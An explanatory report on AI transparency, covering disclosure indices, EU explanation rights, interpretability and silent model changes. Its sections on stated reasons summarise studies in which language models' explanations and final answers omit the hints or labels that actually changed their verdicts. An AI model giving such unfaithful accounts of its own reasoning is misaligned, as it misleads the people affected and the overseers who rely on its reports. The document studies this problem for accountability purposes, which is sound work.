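The Index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and which uses the developer forbids.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports for another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched the companies' websites. They did not score the other ten. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

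Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to send a first response, and many later emailed or met with the researchers. This process raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, so a score partly reflects how much staff time a company spends on the Index.

A developer can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information itself. For example, if it doesn't know how much energy its training used because a cloud company holds the figure, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the company.

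| Company and model | Score | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Closed | Both | Company |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
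| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | Closed | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | Open | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | Closed | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | Closed | Both | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues conclude from this wide range that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company values it, since the market neither forces companies to disclose nor prevents them from doing so. IBM's score is only moderate evidence for this. IBM estimates that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, so the company probably has less to lose from openness than a developer that spends far more on a single model.

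### What companies disclose and what they leave out

Companies did best on topics where disclosure protects them or helps their customers get started:

| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |
| Release, including terms of use and change logs | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Capabilities and how the developer tested them | 40% |
| Basic and deeper properties of the model | 38% |
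| Risks and how the developer tested for them | 32% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 31% |
| Who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| Computing power and environmental impact | 26% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% |
| Size, languages and subjects of the data | 15% |

To earn the point for basic model properties, a company must state the model's size, components, architecture, and types of input and output. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not earn this point or any other on the same topic. Only five companies earned the point for deeper properties, which requires a detailed description of the architecture.

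Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so the vendor in the marking case could not tell whether a model had been trained on the essays in a public test.

Companies were more reluctant to report on risks than on capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for them before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue.

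Developers disclose little about what happens after release. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations, but IBM and Writer said they lack much of the information about how their models are used because their customers run the products. A developer in that position might not know if schools were using its model to mark essays.

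*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reported that no developer disclosed significant information about how users could seek redress for harm. The 2025 edition has no indicator for redress, so a company could now score 100 without telling anyone how to complain about a decision.

### Whether open or business-focused developers disclose more

Developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points, and developers of closed models averaged 35. But IBM accounts for most of this gap, and without it the open developers average 39. The median closed developer scored higher than the median open one, 37 to 32.

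The type of customer seems to matter more. Wan and colleagues classed a company as business-focused if it sold access to its model through an API but had no consumer app. The four business-focused companies averaged 68, compared with 30 for companies with both an API and an app and 23 for the two with only an app. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build on a model, so they have reason to ask how the developer made it.

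All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which might explain part of their lead but not all of it, since Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote theirs and averaged only 36. There are so few companies that one more like Amazon, which scored 39, would narrow the gap considerably.

### Whether transparency really fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the latest change as a fall in transparency, although it mentions that the criteria had changed. Much of the fall disappears when the same companies are compared:

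| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the researchers scoring a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index in 2025 and averaged less than 22.

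Scores also depend on how the researchers gathered information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Across the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. A company's own report can include unpublished facts that researchers could not find themselves.

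This does not explain the whole gap, because companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone could find, such as terms of use or model weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, while the others averaged 3.5.

The rise in 2024 had a similar cause. That was the first year the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public for an average of 16.6 indicators each. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that the Index probably contributed to the improvement. This seems right, since some of the information first appeared in reports written for the Index.

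Even the comparison of seven companies is not like for like, because only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. Another 55 were new, and the rest were revised, some to be stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore lose points.

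However, some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed about earlier models:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens), as well as its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. It gave none of these in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.
- Meta said in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4.

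The evidence supports a real decline at several important developers, especially Meta, but not a 17-point fall across the industry. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, despite the stricter indicators. Later publications often leave out these complications. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), for instance, repeats the 17-point figure without mentioning that the indicators changed.

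### What equal weighting hides

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each score 40. They earn the same 30 points for items such as terms of use, a change log and an acceptable use policy. These are their other ten points:

| Alder discloses | Birch discloses |
|---|---|
| Type and amount of computing hardware | Languages in the training data |
| Computing provider | Subjects covered by the training data |
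| Time taken to train the model | Overlap between training and test data |
| Energy used in training | Results of risk tests |
| Carbon emissions | Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests |
| Water use | How it numbers and retires versions |
| Division of computing power among teams | Numerical precision of the model it serves |
| Organisation chart | Whether it trains on data from users |
| Cost of building the model | How long it keeps data and how it deletes it |
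| Plans for future models | Guidance for companies that build on the model |

An environmental researcher might prefer Alder, but the vendor and the school district would learn far more from Birch. Suppose the district counted each of Birch's ten items three times and everything else once, making the maximum 120. Alder would still have 40 points, or 33%, while Birch would have 60, or 50%. Both the district's weighting and the Index's equal weighting are arbitrary.

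Real companies with similar totals can differ in this way too. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but Google earned ten points that Amazon did not, and Amazon earned eight that Google did not. The district would do better to read the company reports, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) publishes alongside the totals. However, no indicator covers how a model marks essays.

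EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, objected to equal weighting when the first edition came out in October 2023. It calculated that releasing a model's weights and training data earned only three points out of 100, although outsiders can verify few of a developer's claims without them. GPT-4 scored 48 points, including half of those available for methods and basic model properties, even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing important about how it made the model.

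EleutherAI also complained that many indicators suited commercial services and made no sense for a research model. BLOOM-Z, which anyone can download, lost points for having no policies on user data, though its developers never collected any. EleutherAI thought BLOOM-Z deserved a score of 85. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, so they were not neutral, but their objection was fair. It applies less to the 2025 edition, which covers only companies.

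EleutherAI's remaining worry was that companies would treat the Index as a target and hire people to write documents that satisfied it without disclosing much. IBM's 2025 answers show some sign of this, since nearly all of them copied the format of the researchers' examples. But IBM was also the only company to give outsiders, such as auditors, access to its training data, which goes well beyond writing documents. Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, though Wan and colleagues state that these did not affect the scores.

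### Other ways of scoring developers

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried a cheaper method that uses only public documents. Their program searches the web for information on each topic, such as a model's tendency to make things up. Three language models then label the topic as covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent, and the program uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

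Safety tests count for 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, for 20%. Training data counts for 15%, architecture for 4%, and tests of fairness and bias for only 3%.

On this scale xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Stanford Index. The two scores may not be for the same model, since Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for Grok 4.1 and the Stanford researchers scored Grok 3. The scoring weights also make a large difference. A developer could disclose nothing about its training data or architecture and still score 81% in the Atlas if it wrote in detail about everything else.

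The language models may also have scored too generously. When Wan and colleagues compared their own AI agent with human researchers, the agent found extra information for an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information for eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. A majority vote can correct a mistake by one language model, but not when all three give credit for the same vague paragraph. Newer models should do better, and the scoring is cheap enough to repeat whenever a developer changes its documents.

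Rankings also change when researchers ask about a narrower subject. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on how well they disclose changes to models already in use, and the average was 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, although it had come seventh in the Stanford Index. AI21 Labs, third in that Index, came eighth. A vendor worried that an update might alter its marks would find this ranking more useful than the general one.

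Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) grades progress in words instead of points. It covers four practices, including reporting incidents and sharing user feedback, and assesses the leading companies separately from the rest. On incidents and policy violations, for example, it rates the leading companies' progress "moderate" and everyone else's "limited". These grades don't imply more precision than the evidence allows, but they are too broad to help a vendor choose between two developers.

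Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who respectively advise and work for Partnership on AI, argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first ask who will use a disclosure and for what decision. The same advice applies to scoring disclosures. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for German public bodies, is closer to this approach, with a checklist for model documentation based on the EU's code of practice. A school district could make a similar list from its own questions and give no points for information it wouldn't use, such as an organisation chart.

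## Interpretability and the right to an explanation

Model cards, training-data summaries and disclosure scores describe a model in general, but the pupil in the marking case wants to know why a particular essay got its mark. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions like this, without requiring anyone to understand the model's internal workings. According to the EU's highest court, the explanation must still describe what actually happened, but the reasons language models write for their own judgements often omit things that changed the result.

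### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the AI Act is for deployers, such as the school district. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The vendor's instructions must state how accurate the tool is, what affects its accuracy and how people should oversee it. They need to cover performance on particular groups only "when appropriate", and any features that help explain an output only "where applicable". A vendor whose tool has no such features could argue that it has nothing to report about them.

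The Act's *Recital 72* is more ambitious, stating that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. But a recital only guides the reading of a law and creates no duty by itself. From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to tools that mark pupils' work, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected pupil could ask the district for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the pupil to a similar degree, in a way the pupil considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A mark that kept the pupil out of a course might qualify, but a mark for weekly homework probably wouldn't.

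The district could comply without describing the network, by explaining that the tool proposed a 3, that a teacher read the essay and agreed, and that verb errors and a weak conclusion determined the score. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. Under the amended Article 113, however, the rules that classify such tools as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the pupil probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

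The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a similar right. When a machine makes a significant decision about someone without human involvement, that person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An expert for the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of scores that the same method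 had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice decided that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, however complicated the calculation was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the company might tell a customer that they would have passed with five more years at the same address.

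The court also limited companies' ability to refuse an explanation on trade secret grounds. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

None of these provisions requires the district to know what happens inside the model. But the word "actually" in the judgment rules out an explanation that only sounds reasonable. If the tool marked the pupil down for verb errors and the district attributed the low mark to the conclusion, the district would not have explained the principles the tool actually applied.

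An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 could still matter a good deal for schools. If a teacher genuinely reviews the tool's mark, the decision is no longer fully automated and the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 covers any qualifying decision the district takes "on the basis of" the tool's output.

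### Four ways to explain a mark

People use "interpretability" for several different things:

- Readable models: these are simple enough for a person to work out the result by hand.
- Explanations computed afterwards: another program estimates which parts of the input mattered, for example by deleting each sentence in turn and marking the essay again, or by fitting a simple formula that imitates the model on similar essays.
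- Stated reasons: the language model itself writes a justification after giving a mark, or some reasoning before it.
- Internal analysis: researchers measure the numbers inside the network as it runs, and change them to see what happens to the output.

Suppose a readable tool marks essays out of 6. It gives two points for at least 300 words, one for at least four paragraphs, one for at least ten linking words such as "because", and two for no more than three spelling errors per 100 words. The pupil writes 340 words in five paragraphs, with twelve linking words and four spelling errors per 100 words:

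2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4

The pupil can check the sum and see that one fewer spelling error per 100 words would have raised the mark to 6. Anyone can object to the formula, perhaps because a single error makes too much difference or because the spelling rule is hard on second-language writers. But the formula would give the same mark to nonsense with the same counts.

A language model might also give the essay a 4 and add that "the argument is clear, but the conclusion repeats the introduction". This is better advice for a writer, but the pupil can't calculate the mark from it, and the conclusion may have had little effect on the mark.

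A model can even write a justification for a mark it did not choose. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a study of how well essay scoring adapts to new marking criteria, researchers gave a language model an essay with its level already fixed and asked it to explain why the essay deserved it. The explanation may contain good reasons, but it can't have influenced the mark.

### How to test a stated reason

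A justification can describe an essay accurately and still be wrong about why it received its mark. A teacher can confirm that the conclusion repeats the introduction by reading the essay. To find out whether this lowered the mark, someone has to remove the repetition and have the essay marked again.

Suppose the vendor suspects that verb errors mattered, although the marking guide tells markers to ignore grammar. It makes a copy of the essay with the verbs corrected and everything else the same. It then has the tool mark each version 20 times, because a language model can give the same essay different marks on different runs. If the original averages 3.1 and the copy 3.9, the verb errors cost the pupil about 0.8 of a mark. The justification can then be compared with this result:

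| | Justification mentions verb errors | Justification doesn't mention them |
|---|---|---|
| Mark rises when the verbs are corrected | The reason fits the result | The justification omits something that mattered |
| Mark stays the same | The reason may have played no part | No problem found with this feature |

In the top row, the mark is unfair whether or not the justification mentions the grammar errors, because the guide excludes them from marking. An honest justification would only make the unfairness easier to see. If grammar did count under the guide, the mark might be fair even though the pupil received an incomplete explanation.

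The bottom row needs more caution. Verb errors might matter only in combination with another weakness, or their effect might be too small to change a whole-number mark. Corrections can also make an argument clearer, so the corrected copy may differ in more than grammar.

The vendor can run this test on a closed model, since the test needs only essays and marks. It also produces the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, an account of how a different input would have changed the result. But an essay can vary in far more ways than the short list of personal facts used in a credit check, so the test can find only the influences that somebody thinks to look for.

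### What happens when researchers change irrelevant features

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay questions and rewrote each in three ways while trying to keep the content the same. Two open-weight models then marked them from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. The marks still fell on average:

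| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to marks for mathematics and programming. Both models are now old, and Jadhav and colleagues judged for themselves whether the content had stayed the same. Even so, the results give the district a reason to test an instruction such as "ignore grammar" before trusting it. The study analysed only the marks, so it doesn't show whether the written justifications were honest.

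Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did examine the reasons. They asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain the choice briefly. They attached an invented label to each text, such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", then swapped the labels and asked again. The table gives results for 100 pairs of creative writing. The middle column shows how much more often a model chose the first text when it carried the "new" label:

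| Model | Increase, in percentage points | Explanations that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

On factual questions, Qwen's explanations mentioned the date 57% of the time and Gemma's 46%, but the label still changed many of the models' choices. Preferring a newer factual answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be more reliable, but that reasoning doesn't apply to stories. These models are old and current ones may do better, but a school that read only the explanations would have found almost no sign of the problem.

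The reverse test changes something that should affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used pairs of chatbot replies, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. A small Qwen model judged each reply separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 44.4%, and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. A much larger model should do better, but the vendor could easily run this test on its own marking criteria, for example by removing the evidence from an essay and checking whether the mark for evidence falls.

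The district should also test for bias in more than one way. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared ways of signalling a person's race or gender to a model, including names, dialect and explicit statements. Tests that used only one kind of signal gave a different direction of bias from the majority 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. If the district only changed the name on an essay, it might miss a penalty for second-language writers' phrasing.

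### Whether reasoning written before the answer is more reliable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could be more informative than a justification written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. Researchers test how informative it is by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

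A 2025 study by Anthropic researchers found that when a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

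These rates depend heavily on the method. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement or model updates could explain the difference. Classifying the same reasoning differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So neither study provides a general honesty score that a vendor could quote in a model card.

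The differences between hints are more useful. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Similarly, if the pupil appealed and the district used the marking tool to mark the essay again with the first mark visible, that mark might influence the second without appearing in the reasons. The district can avoid this by removing the first mark, as it would for a human marker.

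The answer users see may be less complete than the reasoning behind it. Young searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young's description of this as the models suppressing the acknowledgement seems too strong, since a final answer is often a short summary that has to omit most of the reasoning. But the pupil would normally see only the final answer, so the practical problem is the same.

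Even incomplete reasoning can help the vendor detect unfair marking. If the tool's reasoning included a reference to the pupil's name or a guess at their first language, that would be good evidence that something was wrong. The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence that the marking was fair.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Analysing a model's internals could in principle show whether its stated reasons match its computation. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tried this on essay marking in *Inside the Scorer*, using 25 small open-weight models and 75 essays from an English test for Taiwanese university students.

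They first trained a simple statistical formula to predict the human mark from the numbers inside each network. At the best layer, the formula explained an average of about 77% of the variation in marks for the longest task, but only 43% for the shortest. The networks therefore contained information about the quality of the longer essays, but this does not show that they used it when marking.

Huang and colleagues tested whether models judge qualities such as grammar and vocabulary separately when marking essays. They took 26 good essays and had another model damage one quality at a time. For each network, they averaged the difference in activations between the original and damaged versions to get a "direction" for each quality, which they could add to the network while it was marking. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should raise the mark of an essay with damaged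 grammar much more than the vocabulary direction would.

Across all the comparisons, the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect. The models seemed to rely largely on one shared judgement of quality. If the marking tool worked this way, a report that gave the pupil 2 for grammar and 4 for vocabulary would wrongly imply that the tool had assessed them separately.

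The finding may not hold for the marking tool. The largest model tested had about 10 billion parameters, none of the models had gone through post-training, and most agreed only modestly with the human markers. The pattern was the same in the seven models that agreed most closely with the markers. Human markers also tend to let an overall impression affect their marks for separate qualities, so the models may have learned this from people.

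Huang and colleagues report that the Duolingo English Test divides writing into separate aspects and counts a language model's rating only towards the aspect it concerns. This avoids part of the problem, because the developers can see how much each aspect contributed to the final score, even if they can't see how the model reached its rating.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes the limits of interpreting larger models. The researchers traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said that even on short prompts, its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and people needed hours to make sense of the result. Models and methods have changed a great deal since then, so these figures do not measure what is possible now. But they came from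 prompts of a few dozen words, and an essay with its marking guide may run to more than a thousand.

Researchers are also trying to automatically compare a model's stated reasons with its internal computation. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a network's internal state into words at each step of its reasoning, then train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. This is promising for developers, but the vendor in the marking case couldn't use it because its model is closed.

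### Whether readable models help people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people spot more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a model. Some could see its formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same.

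People who saw the formula of a model that used two facts about each flat were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were given an eight-fact model without its formula, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but not for people who were warned that the flat was unusual.

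The district could apply both ideas by asking teachers to mark a sample of essays before they see the tool's marks and by asking the vendor to flag unusual essays. The participants were members of the public who were estimating flat prices, so experienced teachers might respond differently.

The experiments don't justify keeping a model's formula secret. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which flats the model would misprice because they could read its formula and see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. A readable marking formula would let an auditor find its weak points in the same way, even if it didn't help a teacher with 30 essays to check.

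### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations of opaque models. An explanation computed afterwards can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected doesn't know whether the explanation they received is wrong.

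Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consists of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and past convictions, a simple model often does about as well as a complicated one. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

This argument is strong in a case like CK's, where the inputs were facts such as age and address, but weaker for essays. A formula can count words and spelling errors, but it can't determine whether an example supports the writer's point. Rudin's proposal would still usefully require the vendor to show that its language model's scores match teachers' scores more closely than a readable formula's do, including on essays by second-language writers.

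Critics reply that thorough testing can justify using a system that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works, although nobody is sure how. Similarly, the district could rely on the system if it performed well in tests on essays by the district's own pupils. But good average results wouldn't settle a dispute over one mark, so the district would also need a way to correct individual mistakes, such as having a teacher mark the essay again.

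Human examiners are opaque too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from Thailand's bar exam that one examiner scored 1 and another scored 7. The first gave a low score because the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. The second thought the section was implicit and the conclusion correct. Three language models scored the answer between 5.5 and 6. This is only one example, and may be an extreme one, but it is a good reason not to compare AI with an ideal examiner.

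The examiners' reasons were still useful because they showed that the dispute was about how heavily to penalize one omission. A third examiner could settle that without knowing what the first two had been thinking. A language model's justification can be useful in the same way. If it refers to a repetitive conclusion, the pupil can point to the conclusion and disagree.

However, checking reasons one essay at a time would not reveal every kind of unfairness. The tool might list real faults in essays by second-language writers but overlook similar faults in other pupils' essays. A second-language writer could find nothing false in the justification, and only a comparison with similar essays by other pupils would expose the difference. This comparison is easier with a model than with a human examiner, who might tire or become suspicious if given thousands of altered essays. It is also more urgent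 with a model, because one examiner's habits affect only the essays that person marks, while a fault in the tool could affect every pupil in the district.

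## Differences between the documented model and the system in use

Suppose the school district ran such a comparison last year and found that the marking tool treated second-language writers fairly. The pupil's disputed essay is from this year, and the tool may have changed since the test. Even last year, the tool contained much more than the model the developer had documented.

### What comes between the model and the mark

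The table lists the main layers, roughly in order from the developer to the district. The last column shows whether Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act cover each one.

| Layer | What happens | Who controls it | Whether the annexes cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version update | New weights replace the old ones, sometimes under the same name | Developer | Yes, because developers must keep their documents up to date |
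| Numerical compression | Each weight takes up fewer bits | Whoever runs the model | No |
| Routing | Software sends each request to one of several models | Developer, hosting company or vendor | Partly: regulators can ask how the components of a model with systemic risk fit together |
| Hidden instructions | System prompts accompany each request | Developer and vendor | No |
| Further training | The vendor fine-tunes the model on marked essays | Vendor | Only the developer's own training, and only for regulators |
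| Retrieved documents | The tool looks up the marking guide or sample essays | Vendor and district | No |
| Filters | Software blocks or changes some inputs and outputs | Developer and vendor | No |
| Tools | The model uses other programs, such as a spelling checker | Vendor | Only how the model works with outside software |

The annexes apply to developers, so they cover little of what a vendor adds. They also don't require a developer to warn the vendor before an update.

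From December 2027, the vendor must give the district an accuracy figure that covers all the layers together. The vendor's instructions must also list any changes it has planned. If an unplanned change affects whether the tool complies with the Act, the vendor must have the tool assessed again. But if the developer changes its model and the vendor doesn't notice, the vendor can't act on the change.

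### How a new version can change behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to decide whether each number in a set of 500 primes and 500 composite numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

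The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, they averaged about four characters because it skipped the reasoning and answered "No" to almost every number. These answers were right about half the time. The June version did better than the March version on questions that required combining several facts.

OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so the change was not secret, and both are now very old. But the same thing could happen to the marking tool. An instruction such as "ignore grammar" might work well with one version of a model and badly with the next, even if the new version is better at most other tasks.

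### Whether a service runs the model it names

Many companies sell access to other developers' open-weight models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can check whether such a service runs the weights that the developer published. The customer sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. Because the same model can word its answers differently each time, the customer has to compare many pairs of answers, counting how often the two answers have the same character in the same position.

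Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 34%, and one answer from each matches at 28%. The distance between them is:

30% + 34% − 2 × 28% = 8%

If both ran the same model, the three percentages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. The customer then works out how large a distance chance alone could produce, and only concludes that the models differ if the measured distance is clearly larger.

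In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, covering four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. Eleven endpoints (35%), including all of Perplexity's, differed from the published weights. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed anything that would alter a model's output. One was Together AI, which passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the researchers did not share the results with the company before publication.

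A difference does not prove that a service is worse. The cause could be compression, a hidden watermark or a faulty setting. A service's distance from the original model was only moderately related to its accuracy on programming tasks. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The services may have changed in the two years since, so 35% is not a current estimate.

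The vendor in the marking case uses a closed model, so it has no published weights to compare the model with. It could still save a set of answers on the day it tests the tool and compare later answers with them.

Unofficial resellers are a bigger risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) audited three that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those typical of known models, and another three deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Failing the check suggests, but doesn't prove, that a reseller substituted another model, though an accuracy gap this large is serious whatever the cause. The district can reduce this risk by asking the vendor where it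 buys the model.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that customers might not know about. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to endpoints at ten companies and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They monitored 189 endpoints, some for only part of that period. The probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range.

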